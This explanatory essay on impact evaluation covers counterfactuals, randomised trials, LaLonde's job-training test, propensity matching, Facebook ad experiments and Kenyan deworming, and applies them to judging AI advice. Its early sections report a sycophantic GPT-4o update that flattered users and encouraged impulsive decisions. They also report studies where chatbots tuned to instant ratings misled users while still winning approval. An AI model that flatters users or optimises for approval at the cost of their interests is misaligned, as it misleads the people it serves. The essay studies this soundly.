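# Impact evaluation in development aid and public policy, and what it teaches about judging AI advice

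## What it means to measure the effect of advice

Impact evaluation is the study of whether a programme, a policy or a piece of advice caused the outcomes that came after it. *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, an OECD working paper (Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), defines it as evaluation that tries to quantify a programme's effects by asking what would have happened without it. Economists and statisticians developed the methods of impact evaluation by studying job training, cash transfers and school programmes. The same question applies to AI assistants, because people ask them whether to consolidate a loan, see a doctor or leave a job, and many act on the reply. A user can rate the reply within seconds, but its consequences may take years to appear, and by then other events, such as a new employer, an illness or a rise in interest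 rates, will also have affected the user's finances.

### Instant ratings and delayed consequences

AI companies use the ratings anyway, since they are plentiful and cheap to collect. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. A small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI released it, began withdrawing it three days later and afterwards described the release as the wrong call. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus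 on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That would be an improvement, though people can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that has made them poorer.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how ratings of a chatbot's advice can differ from its results. They asked 200 online participants to choose a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, from a list whose details only a chatbot could look up. They randomly assigned half the participants to a chatbot they had trained on immediate feedback, and half to one they had trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 as soon as they had decided, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. The rating for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65,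 while the rating for the other was 3.69 before and 3.71 after. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 23% for the other. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between the first rating and how well the choice had served the participant.

The task was easy to score because the truth about the television existed all along and took a minute to reveal, with nothing else to interfere in between. Real conversations are harder to score. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, with which Sharma and McCain were affiliated. It looked for exchanges that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over a moral judgement or a personal decision.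 In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, such exchanges earned thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average where the transcript showed that users had acted on Claude's words, typically by sending a message it had drafted, and regretted it. Where users had taken on a false belief and acted on it, approval stayed above average, presumably because they had not noticed that the belief was false. The researchers worked with single conversations, which rarely show what a user did next, and they had no ratings of other replies the same users might have received.

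### The counterfactual and selection bias

Those missing replies are an example of a general problem. Each person has two potential outcomes, one if she gets the advice and one if she does not. The effect of the advice on her is the difference between them, but nobody can observe both. The counterfactual is the outcome the same person, firm or country would have had without the advice. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* calls a counterfactual a statistical description, which is a useful caution because no method can recover one individual's unseen outcome. A study can estimate an average effect, the mean of the individual differences across a group, if other people's results can stand in for the unseen ones.

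A badly chosen comparison group can reverse the measured effect of advice. In an invented example, some people ask a chatbot about their debts, others do not, and a researcher looks up what everyone owes a year later.

| Average debt after a year (invented figures) | With the chatbot's advice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People who asked | £4,000 | £4,600 (nobody can observe this) |
| People who did not ask | unknown | £1,500 |

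The researcher can see £4,000 and £1,500. On that comparison the advice cost the people who took it £2,500. In fact it saved them £600, because without it they would have owed £4,600. The other £3,100 is the gap that would have separated the two groups if the chatbot had never existed: people ask about debt because they are in trouble. Evaluators call this gap selection bias, the error that arises when those who receive advice would have fared differently anyway. The sum works for any comparison of this kind:

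observed difference = effect + selection bias

£2,500 = −£600 + £3,100

The proof is one line. Write Y₁ for a person's debt with the advice and Y₀ for her debt without it. The researcher observes the mean of Y₁ among askers minus the mean of Y₀ among non-askers. Subtract the mean of Y₀ among askers and add it back:

[mean Y₁ (askers) − mean Y₀ (askers)] + [mean Y₀ (askers) − mean Y₀ (non-askers)]

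The first bracket is the effect on those who asked and the second is the selection bias. Neither shrinks as the sample grows, so with ten million users instead of ten thousand, the researcher would get a more precise but equally wrong estimate of £2,500.

Selection bias can also make advice look better than it is. People who ask a chatbot how to negotiate a pay rise may be the ones whose employers were already about to offer it, so the chatbot would seem to help even if its advice had no effect. Comparing askers with their own past doesn't help much either. Suppose people owed £3,200 when they asked for advice about debt, and their debt grew by £800 over the next year. The advice would look harmful, even if their debt would have grown by £1,400 without it. The company behind the chatbot has even less to go on, because its records cover the people who asked and may contain nothing about those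 who didn't.

### What randomisation does

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the offer of advice. Suppose that 2,000 people come to a service with questions about debt, and a computer picks 1,000 of them at random to use the chatbot. Both halves come from the same population, so without advice they would have the same average debt, give or take the luck of the draw. The half without the chatbot ends the year owing about £4,600, and this fills in the number missing from the table, which is what the chatbot users would have owed without it. Averaged over all the ways the draw could have gone, the selection bias is zero. This is true even of differences that nobody recorded, such as a spendthrift partner or a resolve to do better, whereas statistical adjustment cannot guarantee it. The trial measures the effect on people who bring debt questions to a service, not on the people owing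 £1,500 who never came.

Researchers report a confidence interval to show how far luck may have moved a result. The interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in a set share of repeated trials, usually 95%. Researchers often divide an effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies from person to person, so that they can compare results in different units. If debts in the invented trial had an SD of £3,000, a saving of £600 would be an effect of 0.2 SD, with a confidence interval from a saving of about £340 to one of about £860. With only 100 people in each half, the interval would stretch from a saving of £1,430 to an extra debt of £230.

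Selection bias can return even after a fair draw. If people overwhelmed by debt change their phone numbers and drop out of the follow-up, and more of them drop out of one half than the other, the two halves are no longer comparable. A trial can also measure the wrong thing. Software companies routinely run randomised comparisons called A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. OpenAI ran one on the update that it later withdrew. The test compared ratings, preferences and usage, which evaluators call surrogate outcomes because they are early measures used in place of later consequences. Selection bias was probably not the problem in that test.

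Social scientists borrowed random assignment from agriculture and medicine. In the United States, researchers in New Jersey began in 1968 to assign low-income families at random to different guaranteed incomes, and trials of job training and welfare programmes followed. Development economists adopted the method later. In 2006 a working group of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, published *When Will We Ever Learn?*, which called for impact evaluation when very few social programmes had undergone any. *Breakthrough to Policy Use* (Kaufman, Glassman and colleagues, 2022) describes the growth since then. The working group's efforts led to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, whose database held more than 10,000 records of impact evaluations by April 2022, and in 2019 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the Nobel Prize in Economics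 for their experimental work on poverty. *An Introduction to the "Handbook of Field Experiments"* lists economists who had doubted the method or came from other traditions and now take part in trials, including Daron Acemoglu and Martin Ravallion. Critics still object that trials are slow and expensive, that they favour small interventions over structural reform, and that a result from one place may not hold in another. Governments use impact evaluations less than they could, which Jacobzone and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of money and skills and partly to officials' assumption that their programmes already work.

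### Offering advice and following it

A researcher can randomly assign the offer of advice but can seldom make anyone take it. Suppose, in another invented trial, that 20% of the people without the offer miss a loan payment and 17% of the people with it do. The difference of 3 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the advice, whether or not a person used it. Now suppose that only 60% of those with the offer used the chatbot. Comparing them with the 40% who ignored it would undo the randomisation, since people who use an adviser differ from people who do not. The standard correction instead divides the 3 points by uptake, the share who used the advice, which gives an effect on users of 5 points (3 ÷ 0.6). This works because the 3 points are a weighted average of the effect on the 60% who used the advice and an effect of zero on the 40% who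 did not.

The zero is an assumption. The offer must have done nothing for those who ignored it, and nobody without the offer may have got hold of the chatbot. If 20% of them did, the offer raised uptake by only 40 points, and the same 3 points imply an effect of 7.5 points, which then applies only to people whose use of the chatbot depended on the offer. (An economist would say that the lottery serves here as an instrumental variable: it changes who gets the advice and affects the outcome in no other way.)

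The assumption that a service has no effect on people who don't use it is hard to defend for advice, because it is unclear what counts as using it. A man may read a chatbot's repayment plan, dislike it, and call his bank that afternoon because reading it frightened him. Suppose the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points, and 60% of people read the reply but only 30% carry it out. Dividing the effect by the share who read the reply gives 5 points, while dividing by the share who carried it out gives 10. The larger number is correct only if reading without acting has no effect. The intention-to-treat effect doesn't require that assumption, and it is the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether to provide the service. The effect adjusted for use is more relevant to a user who already plans to follow the advice.

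In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report that 75% of participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. These are self-reports, and some participants may already have planned to do what the AI advised. Following advice is therefore not evidence that the advice had an effect, even when the person who followed it is doing well. Uptake also depends partly on how well the assistant argues. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. A new version of an assistant could therefore change the effect of a recommendation without changing the recommendation itself.

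### Why advice is harder to evaluate than a pill or a cash grant

Everyone in the treatment group of a drug trial gets the same tablet, and a household in a cash trial gets a known sum. People who consult an AI assistant get different replies, depending on what they asked, how they asked it and what they left out. A trial therefore evaluates the assistant as a whole, over the questions its users happened to ask. The average saving of £600 in the debt example could mean that everyone saved £600, or that half the users saved £2,000 while the other half lost £800. In both cases the trial would show a benefit on average, but it would not show whether any one user received good advice. Researchers can split the results by age, income or type of question, but if they split them often enough, some group will show an effect by chance.

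There is also no good placebo for advice. A sugar pill can pass for the real drug, but people generally know whether they have talked to an adviser, and knowing this may affect what they tell a researcher about their well-being. Debts recorded on a credit file are less prone to this bias than self-reported moods.

The hardest thing to establish may be what the comparison group does instead. A person who isn't given a pill usually goes without the drug, but a person who isn't given the chatbot can still ask her brother, search the web, visit a debt charity or open a different chatbot. The £4,600 she would have owed without the chatbot already reflects whatever she learned there. The effect of advice is therefore always relative to the next best advice within reach. The same chatbot, giving the same replies, could save people £600 each in a town with no debt adviser and nothing in a town with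 a free one on the high street.

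## Job training in the United States: can statistics replace a randomised trial?

Because randomised trials are slow and expensive, researchers often collect records of people who did and did not use a service and adjust statistically for the differences between them. They can seldom check whether the adjustment worked, because they don't know the true effect. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), the economist Robert LaLonde made this check using an American employment programme that had run a randomised trial.

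### The programme and its trial

The National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to people employers seldom hired. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC) ran it in the mid-1970s for former drug addicts, former offenders, high school dropouts and women who had spent years on welfare. It randomly assigned 6,616 qualified applicants at ten sites to a treatment or control group. The treatment group got a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, worked in crews of three to five and met often with a counsellor. The control group got no help from the programme. Participants' pay started below that of a regular job and rose with good work and attendance. In Hartford some worked at a petrol station and others at a printing shop, so the trial evaluated a mixture of jobs, much as a trial of a chatbot evaluates a mixture of replies. The programme cost about $9,100 for each woman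 on welfare and $6,800 for each of the others, in 1982 dollars.

Interviewers asked both groups about their earnings at the start and every nine months afterwards, up to four times. Of the people due for an interview in the 27th month, 72% of the treatment group and 68% of the control group completed it. LaLonde compared people who completed it with those who did not and thought any bias from the missing interviews might be small.

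Women in the treatment group earned $851 more than the controls in 1979, and men earned $886 more in 1978 ($5,976 against $5,090). The 95% confidence interval for the men runs from a loss of about $50 to a gain of about $1,800, so even the trial's estimate was rough.

### LaLonde's test

LaLonde kept the 297 treated men whose earnings he could follow and replaced the 425 men in the randomised control group with men from national surveys. He took about 2,500 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and 15,992 from the Current Population Survey (CPS). For the CPS men, he used earnings from Social Security records. He then applied the statistical methods that economists were using to evaluate training programmes. A method that worked should have given an estimate close to the trial's $886.

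The survey men were quite different from the trainees. In 1975, before the programme, the trainees earned about $3,100 on average, the CPS men $13,650 and the PSID men $19,056. Imbens and Xu (2024) show in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, a later reassessment, that 17% of the trainees were married, compared with 71% of the CPS men and 87% of the PSID men.

In 1978 the trainees earned $8,870 less than the CPS men. The randomised control group makes it possible to split this difference into the effect and the selection bias, which nobody could have done in the invented debt example:

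−$8,870 = $886 − $9,756

The $9,756 is the gap between the control group and the CPS men. Neither group went through the programme, so the programme cannot have caused the gap.

Regression, the most common form of adjustment, estimates how earnings vary with recorded characteristics and then compares people as if those characteristics were equal. After adjustment for age, schooling and race, the CPS comparison put the programme's effect on earnings at −$4,416. When LaLonde also adjusted for marital status and 1975 earnings, the estimate was −$805. A policymaker with only that last figure would have concluded that the programme reduced men's earnings.

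LaLonde also compared growth in earnings, a method called difference-in-differences. The trainees' earnings rose by $2,910 between 1975 and 1978 and those of the CPS men by $1,196, which suggests an effect of $1,714, about twice the trial's estimate. But the randomised controls' earnings rose by $2,063 without the programme. People tend to enter training after an unusually bad year and would have recovered part of the loss anyway. This pattern is called the Ashenfelter dip, after the economist who described it in 1978. When LaLonde allowed earnings growth to vary with age, the estimate fell from $1,714 to $195.

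He also tried narrower survey groups, such as men who were out of work in the spring of 1976. When he controlled for every recorded characteristic, the estimated effects from the six groups ranged from −$1,228 to $1,466. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing among the models. An economist without the trial's results could have defended several of these estimates, and LaLonde warned that other non-randomised evaluations might contain large, unnoticed errors.

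### Matching people by propensity score

Regression may have failed in these cases because it used data on thousands of surveyed men who were very different from the trainees. Its estimate of what a 25-year-old dropout would have earned without training depended partly on the earnings of married men in steady jobs. Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, tried to compare each trainee only with surveyed men who resembled him.

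Exact matches are rare when a researcher has to compare people on age, schooling, race, marital status and several years of earnings at once. The propensity score reduces all of these to one number, the probability that a person with given characteristics is in the treatment group rather than the comparison group. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that matching on this number can be enough. By definition, among men with a score of 0.3, 30% of the married men are trainees, and so are 30% of the single men. The trainees and the survey men with that score therefore include the same proportion of married men, and the same goes for every other characteristic in the score.

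Dehejia and Wahba wanted two years of pre-programme earnings, so they used only the men whose earnings they could establish for both 1974 and 1975. That left 185 trainees and 260 randomised controls. Many of these men had been out of work for a long time, and the programme seems to have helped such men more. The trial estimate for this subsample was a gain of $1,794.

1. They pooled the 185 trainees with the men from one survey and fitted a model that predicted from a man's characteristics whether he was a trainee. The predicted probability was his score.
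2. They sorted the men into bands with similar scores and checked whether trainees and survey men in each band had similar characteristics. If not, they added terms to the model, such as the square of age, and checked again.
3. They discarded survey men whose scores were lower than that of any trainee. This removed 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men and 1,333 of the 2,490 PSID men.
4. They paired each trainee with the survey man whose score was closest, and used the same survey man several times if necessary.
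5. They subtracted the survey man's 1978 earnings from the trainee's and averaged the 185 differences.

| Estimated effect on men's 1978 earnings | Raw difference | After regression | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees and randomised controls | $1,794 | – | – |
| Trainees and PSID men | −$15,205 | $731 | $1,691 |
| Trainees and CPS men | −$8,498 | $972 | $1,582 |

Matching removed nearly all of an error of up to $17,000. It also has an advantage over regression: the first four steps do not use 1978 earnings, so a researcher cannot keep adjusting the score until the effect looks right. The estimates were imprecise, however. The 185 trainees were matched to only 56 different PSID men, and the 95% confidence interval around the $1,691 estimate runs from a loss of about $2,600 to a gain of about $6,000. Luck probably helped the estimate come within about $100 of the trial's result.

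### The dispute over the repair

Smith and Todd, in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, applied matching to the same programme and found that the results depended heavily on the variables used in the score and the men included in the sample. Dehejia and Wahba had already seen some of this sensitivity. When they left out 1974 earnings and averaged within bands, the estimates from three PSID groups ranged from −$1,023 to $482. Dehejia (2005) replied to Smith and Todd, in *Practical propensity score matching*, that a researcher needs a separate specification of the score for each comparison. This is reasonable, because a model that balances one sample may not balance another, but no specification can balance a characteristic that nobody recorded.

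Both sides' results depend on an assumption that statisticians call unconfoundedness: among men with the same recorded characteristics, whether a man was a trainee is unrelated to what he would have earned without the programme. If the trainees had more or less stamina than survey men with the same age, schooling and past earnings, the assumption fails and matching gives the wrong answer, even if the scores match closely. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody can observe what the trainees would have earned without the programme.

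Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data using ten methods, from a simple difference in means to recent machine-learning techniques. They examined overlap, the requirement that every trainee have counterparts with similar characteristics in the comparison group, which anyone with the data can check by comparing the scores. In Dehejia and Wahba's PSID comparison, more than half of the trainees had scores above 0.8, but only seven survey men did. Any estimate for those trainees depends on those seven men or on extrapolation. Researchers can restore overlap by dropping trainees without counterparts, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining trainees.

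When Imbens and Xu did this, the methods agreed more closely. With the CPS men, they dropped 21 trainees, and the other estimates clustered around the trial's estimate of $1,911 for those who remained. With the PSID men, the trial's estimate for the remaining trainees was $306, while the other estimates were all negative, though the samples were by then so small that the gap could have been due to chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the estimates were also negative, while the trial's was $886. Overlap therefore makes the choice of method matter less, but methods that agree can still all be wrong if they use the same incomplete records.

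They also ran placebo tests, which estimate a programme's effect on something it cannot have changed. They chose earnings in 1975, before these men entered the programme, and left that year's earnings and employment out of the adjustment. With the randomised controls, the estimated effect was close to zero. With men from the surveys as the comparison group, every method gave a large negative estimate, even after the researchers had improved the overlap.

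A failed placebo test does not prove that the main estimate is wrong. The main analysis could be sound if the crucial variable was earnings in 1975, which it includes, but it is biased too if the groups differed in something unrecorded, such as perseverance. The test cannot distinguish the two cases. Passing the test does not prove that the estimate is right either, though it can be good evidence when the records go back far enough. Imbens and Xu cite a study of lottery players in Massachusetts that passes easily, with earnings recorded for six years before the win.

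Without the trial, an economist would have had no good reason to prefer the comparison that came out right. Imbens and Xu regard the pairing of Dehejia and Wahba's trainees with the CPS men as an outlier, and even there only the average effect was accurate. When they used the full CPS comparison to estimate the effect for each kind of trainee, the estimates ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, and more than a quarter were losses. With the randomised controls, the range was from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. This inaccuracy is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know which people a service helps and which it harms.

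### Do thousands of variables solve the problem?

The job training studies had about ten facts on each man, while digital platforms have thousands on each user. If the problem is missing variables, more detailed data might solve it. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, repeated LaLonde's exercise with data that detailed.

The study used 663 randomised experiments that advertisers in the United States had started on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each one, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group or a control group. When the advertiser's ad won the automatic auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up ad instead. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. The others missed it for reasons such as seldom logging in or another advertiser bidding more.

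The researchers imitated an advertiser who had run no experiment by ignoring the control group and comparing test-group users who saw the ad with those who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 variables, including age, number of friends, interests, recent activity and past dealings with the advertiser. They also had Facebook's own estimate of how likely each user was to respond to the ad. One method averaged within bands of the propensity score, much as Dehejia and Wahba had done. The other, double machine learning, used one model to predict who would see the ad and another to predict who would act, and combined them so that errors in either had less effect on the result.

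They measured effects as lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the share of exposed users who took an action, relative to the share who would have done so without seeing the ad.

| Median lift | Randomised experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity-score bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
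| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In about four comparisons out of five, adjusting for the variables brought each method closer to the experiment than a raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users. But the typical error was larger than the effect. The median gap between double machine learning and the experiment was 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final ones. In about three-quarters of cases, the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

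Adjustment left so much bias because people who spend a lot of time online both see more ads and buy more online, and because Facebook deliberately shows ads to users it expects to respond. To undo that selection, Gordon and colleagues would have needed to know, for every ad auction, how likely the ad was to take part, win and reach the screen. Platforms typically don't keep such records, and there are probably billions of auctions a day. The researchers think better data would reduce the bias more than better models would, but they doubt that any platform could justify the expense of collecting it.

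Advertising is hard to evaluate because its effects are small. For final steps, the median ad produced about two extra actions per 10,000 people who saw it, and a slight difference between the groups can outweigh that. Advice on a mortgage or a medicine might well have larger effects, so the relative errors could be smaller. In other ways, the Facebook test was easier than an evaluation of advice would be, since both groups used the same platform and the researchers could observe the outcome.

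### Inferring the effect of AI advice from usage logs

People who ask an AI assistant about debt often explain why: they have lost a job, or a bailiff has written to them. The assistant's logs therefore contain information that neither the surveys nor Facebook had. This information doesn't help a researcher compare people who asked with people who did not, because only those who asked wrote it down. A user whose record includes a bailiff's letter has no counterpart among the non-users, so there is no overlap. If the researcher leaves the letter out of the matching, overlap returns, but unconfoundedness fails.

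Comparing two people who both asked for advice is more promising. Suppose a company wants to know whether people do better when its assistant recommends a consolidation loan or a debt charity. The recommendation depends on what the user wrote and on chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The company could put the same message to the same model a hundred times and count how often it recommends the loan. That share is a propensity score, which the company can measure directly instead of inferring from personal characteristics. Among users whose messages lead the model to recommend the loan 40% of the time, chance decided who got that recommendation, as in a trial.

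This works only if the company reruns the model with everything it was given, including earlier messages and any stored details about the user. If the model always recommends the charity to people who mention bailiffs, those people have to be left out, like the trainees who had no counterpart. The researcher must also not adjust for anything the user wrote after the recommendation, because the recommendation may have influenced it. Imbens and Xu repeat Rosenbaum's old warning against adjusting for variables that the treatment may have changed.

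Researchers who compare users with non-users should at least run a placebo test. If the chatbot appears to have reduced people's debts in the year before they first used it, the comparison is biased. Passing this test would be less reassuring here than in the study of lottery players, because people often seek advice just after something happens to them. A man who loses his job on Monday and asks about his mortgage on Tuesday may have the same earnings history as a neighbour who is still employed.

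All these methods need a record of the outcome. Facebook gets one from code that advertisers place on their websites to report each purchase. A chat log rarely contains the outcome, so an AI company would have to follow up with people or get their permission to check bank or credit records.

A company that can do that has little reason to rely on matching, because it already controls which model answers whom. Facebook offers advertisers its experiments at no extra charge, since it loses only the small difference in price between the winning ad and the runner-up. An AI company could run an A/B test on questions about debt to measure the effect of one version of its assistant relative to another. To measure the effect of having the assistant at all, it would have to turn some people away.

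## School deworming in Kenya: twenty years of follow-up

An organisation that cannot serve everyone at once can run a trial without permanently denying anyone the service. It chooses at random who gets the service first and compares them with those still waiting. A charity in western Kenya did roughly this with deworming tablets in 1998, and researchers have followed some of the pupils ever since. The Conversation's *How re-analysing the data of scientific research can change the findings* gives the trial much of the credit for starting the movement towards randomised trials in development economics. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about the trial's results.

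### The trial and its first results

Intestinal worms infect about one person in five worldwide and can leave children anaemic, weak and stunted. Deworming drugs are safe and cost less than a dollar per child per year. Testing a child costs far more, so the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends treating whole schools where more than 20% of people are infected. In Busia, a farming district near Lake Victoria, more than 90% of pupils had worms, and over a third had moderate or heavy infections.

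The charity, Internationaal Christelijk Steunfonds (ICS), worked with 75 primary schools and more than 30,000 pupils, and lacked the money and staff to start everywhere at once. The economists Edward Miguel, Michael Kremer and Sylvie Moulin listed the schools by area and size and assigned them in turn to three groups of 25. The first group began treatment in 1998, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001. Later studies combine the first two as the treatment group and use the third as the control group. On average, the treatment group was assigned 2.4 more years of deworming than the control group, so the long-run results measure the effect of those extra years, not of deworming compared with none.

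Pupils took albendazole twice a year against roundworm, hookworm and whipworm. In the minority of schools where schistosomiasis was common, they also took praziquantel once a year. Teachers told them to wash their hands, wear shoes and keep out of fresh water. About 75% of pupils in the treatment group took the drugs, compared with under 5% in the control group. The researchers assigned whole schools to treatment or control because worms spread through contaminated soil, and treating half a class would have protected the other half too.

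*Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) reported that moderate and heavy infections were 25 percentage points less common in treated schools after a year. Attendance, which fieldworkers checked on unannounced visits, was about 5 points higher in treated schools over the two years. Exam results did not improve, which was a bad sign if attendance was supposed to be a surrogate outcome for learning. Nobody could yet tell whether the programme had done any lasting good.

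### Tracing the pupils

In 2003 the researchers launched the Kenya Life Panel Survey, a random sample of about 7,500 people who had been in grades 2 to 7 in 1998. They interviewed them in 2003–05, 2007–09, 2011–14 and 2017–19, with more interviews up to 2021. They kept each person in the group of their 1998 school, even if that person had since changed schools or dropped out.

Interviewers travelled to Nairobi, Mombasa and abroad to find people who had left Busia. The spread of mobile phones made the search easier. Interviewing only people who still lived in Busia would have been much cheaper, but it would have reintroduced selection bias. People from the treatment schools were more likely to live in towns and cities, where wages are usually higher, so a local survey would have missed many of those who gained most.

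The interviewers searched for people in two stages. In an invented example, an ordinary search finds 60% of the sample. The interviewers then pick some of the missing 40% at random, look much harder for them, and find 60% of those. Each person found in the second search counts for several others whom nobody looked for, so the effective rate is 60% + (0.6 × 40%) = 84%. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the actual effective rate in the 2017–19 round was also 84% of those still alive.

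The follow-up rate was similar in the treatment and control groups, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people were missing from each. In the 2019–21 interviews, treated women were about 5 points less likely to take part than control women, and treated men were about 4 points more likely than control men. Either gap could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded about 1,000 people who had received training vouchers or cash grants in later trials, because that help could also have raised their incomes.

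### Consumption and earnings after twenty years

*Worms at Work* (Baird, Hicks and colleagues, 2015) estimated that, ten years after the programme began, deworming had earned an annual return of 32% on its cost. But many participants were still in school, so the wage results covered only part of the sample, and the researchers used the number of meals people ate as a stand-in for their standard of living.

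By the 2017–19 round most participants were between 29 and 35. Interviewers asked about spending on more than 150 items and about income from jobs, businesses and farming. Before analysing the new data, Hamory and colleagues named yearly consumption per person in the participant's household and the participant's own yearly earnings as their two main outcomes. Their estimates pool several rounds of the survey and are in 2017 dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. They report uncertainty as standard errors, and the 95% confidence intervals below extend about two standard errors on either side of each estimate.

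| Effect of the head start | Consumption per year (95% interval) | Earnings per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $305 (−$7 to $617) | $80 (−$69 to $229) |
| Men | $513 (−$83 to $1,109) | $118 (−$143 to $379) |
| Women | $89 (−$174 to $352) | $41 (−$81 to $163) |
| Over 12 in 1998 | $886 ($449 to $1,323) | $258 ($46 to $470) |
| 12 or under in 1998 | −$179 (−$542 to $184) | −$75 (−$271 to $121) |

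The $305 is a 14% gain, and the $80 is a 6.5% gain. Both intervals include zero, as Hamory and colleagues acknowledge. Their abstract gives the 14% alongside a 13% gain in hourly earnings, which was not one of the two main outcomes. The hourly figure leaves out anyone who worked less than ten hours a week, so deworming may have affected who was included in the comparison. Its interval runs from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 28%.

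The headline estimate also depends on which survey rounds it includes. A draft that Kremer (2020) presented as *The Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming in Kenya* reported gains of 10% in consumption and 7% in total earnings. The 10% matches the published estimate for the 2017–19 round alone. Adding the 2011–14 round, in which only a sixth of the participants answered the consumption questions, raised the published headline figure to 14%. The researchers had planned both analyses in advance, so they weren't searching for a good result, but the difference shows how imprecise the estimate is.

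In the table, people who were over 12 when the programme started consumed 46% more than their counterparts in the control group, while younger pupils consumed 8% less. The result for the older group holds after correcting for having tested several groups. The difference by age is surprising because the researchers had predicted that age would matter little by this round, and infection levels had been similar at both ages. The older treated pupils did stay in school almost half a year longer than the older controls, but that much schooling would normally raise income by only a few per cent. Hamory and colleagues suggest two other reasons, neither of which was part of the original theory. Many older control pupils left school before the third group's treatment began and so got no deworming at all, and older treated pupils more often heard about jobs from old classmates.

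The results for women are also puzzling, because they gained little income even though deworming improved their schooling, test scores and self-reported health more than men's. The researchers point out that women in the sample did about three times as much housework as men and had fewer opportunities for paid work outside farming.

### Deaths among the participants' children

Most participants now have children of their own. The latest version of *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Asman and colleagues, May 2026) uses the participants' birth histories to count deaths before the age of five among about 10,000 children. Among children of the control group, 74 of every 1,000 died. Among children of the treatment group, there were 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 (interval 3 to 31 fewer), a fall of 23%. The estimates for children of treated mothers and of treated fathers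 were similar, though neither was precise enough to rule out zero effect.

In 2001 ICS began charging parents for the drugs in a randomly chosen half of the treatment schools, and the share of pupils taking them there fell from 75% to 18%. Among children later born to people from those schools, about 15 more per 1,000 died. This is what one would expect if the drugs reduced child deaths, and chance differences in the original division of schools can't easily explain it.

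An earlier version by Walker, Huang and colleagues (2023) attributed the fall in deaths to better health, education and living standards, later childbearing, living in towns and more use of health care. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of working papers, asked two evaluators to assess that version. They found it generally credible but raised some concerns (Lane 2024, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). In *Intergenerational Human Capital Impacts and Complementarities in Kenya*, Duhon, Fernald and colleagues (2024) have begun studying the children's own development in a sample of 3,500 aged three to eight.

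### The 2015 re-analyses

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation paid epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine to check the original study. Miguel and Kremer gave them the data, the code and a list of known mistakes. In *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015) repeated the original calculations step by step.

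Most of the results came out the same, including the fall in infections and the higher attendance in treated schools. The serious errors affected the estimated benefit to neighbouring schools. The code that counted pupils living near each school stopped after 12 schools when it should have allowed for up to 75, and it used the wrong variable for pupils between 3 and 6 kilometres away. After Aiken and colleagues corrected these errors, they found little evidence that attendance had risen in nearby schools. Miguel and Kremer had added that benefit to the gain inside treated schools and reported a total of 7.5 percentage points. The corrected total was 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Miguel and Kremer had also labelled a fall in anaemia as significant when it was not.

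These corrections don't touch the twenty-year estimates, which compare treated schools with control schools and use a new dataset for the local population. The second re-analysis raised a problem that might. Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015), in a companion paper with the same title, dropped the original method and analysed attendance as an epidemiologist would. They compared average attendance in treated and control schools separately for each year:

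- In 1998 it was 5.5 points higher in treated schools, with an interval from 1.5 points lower to 12.4 points higher.
- In 1999 it was 2.2 points higher, with an interval from 4.0 points lower to 8.3 points higher.

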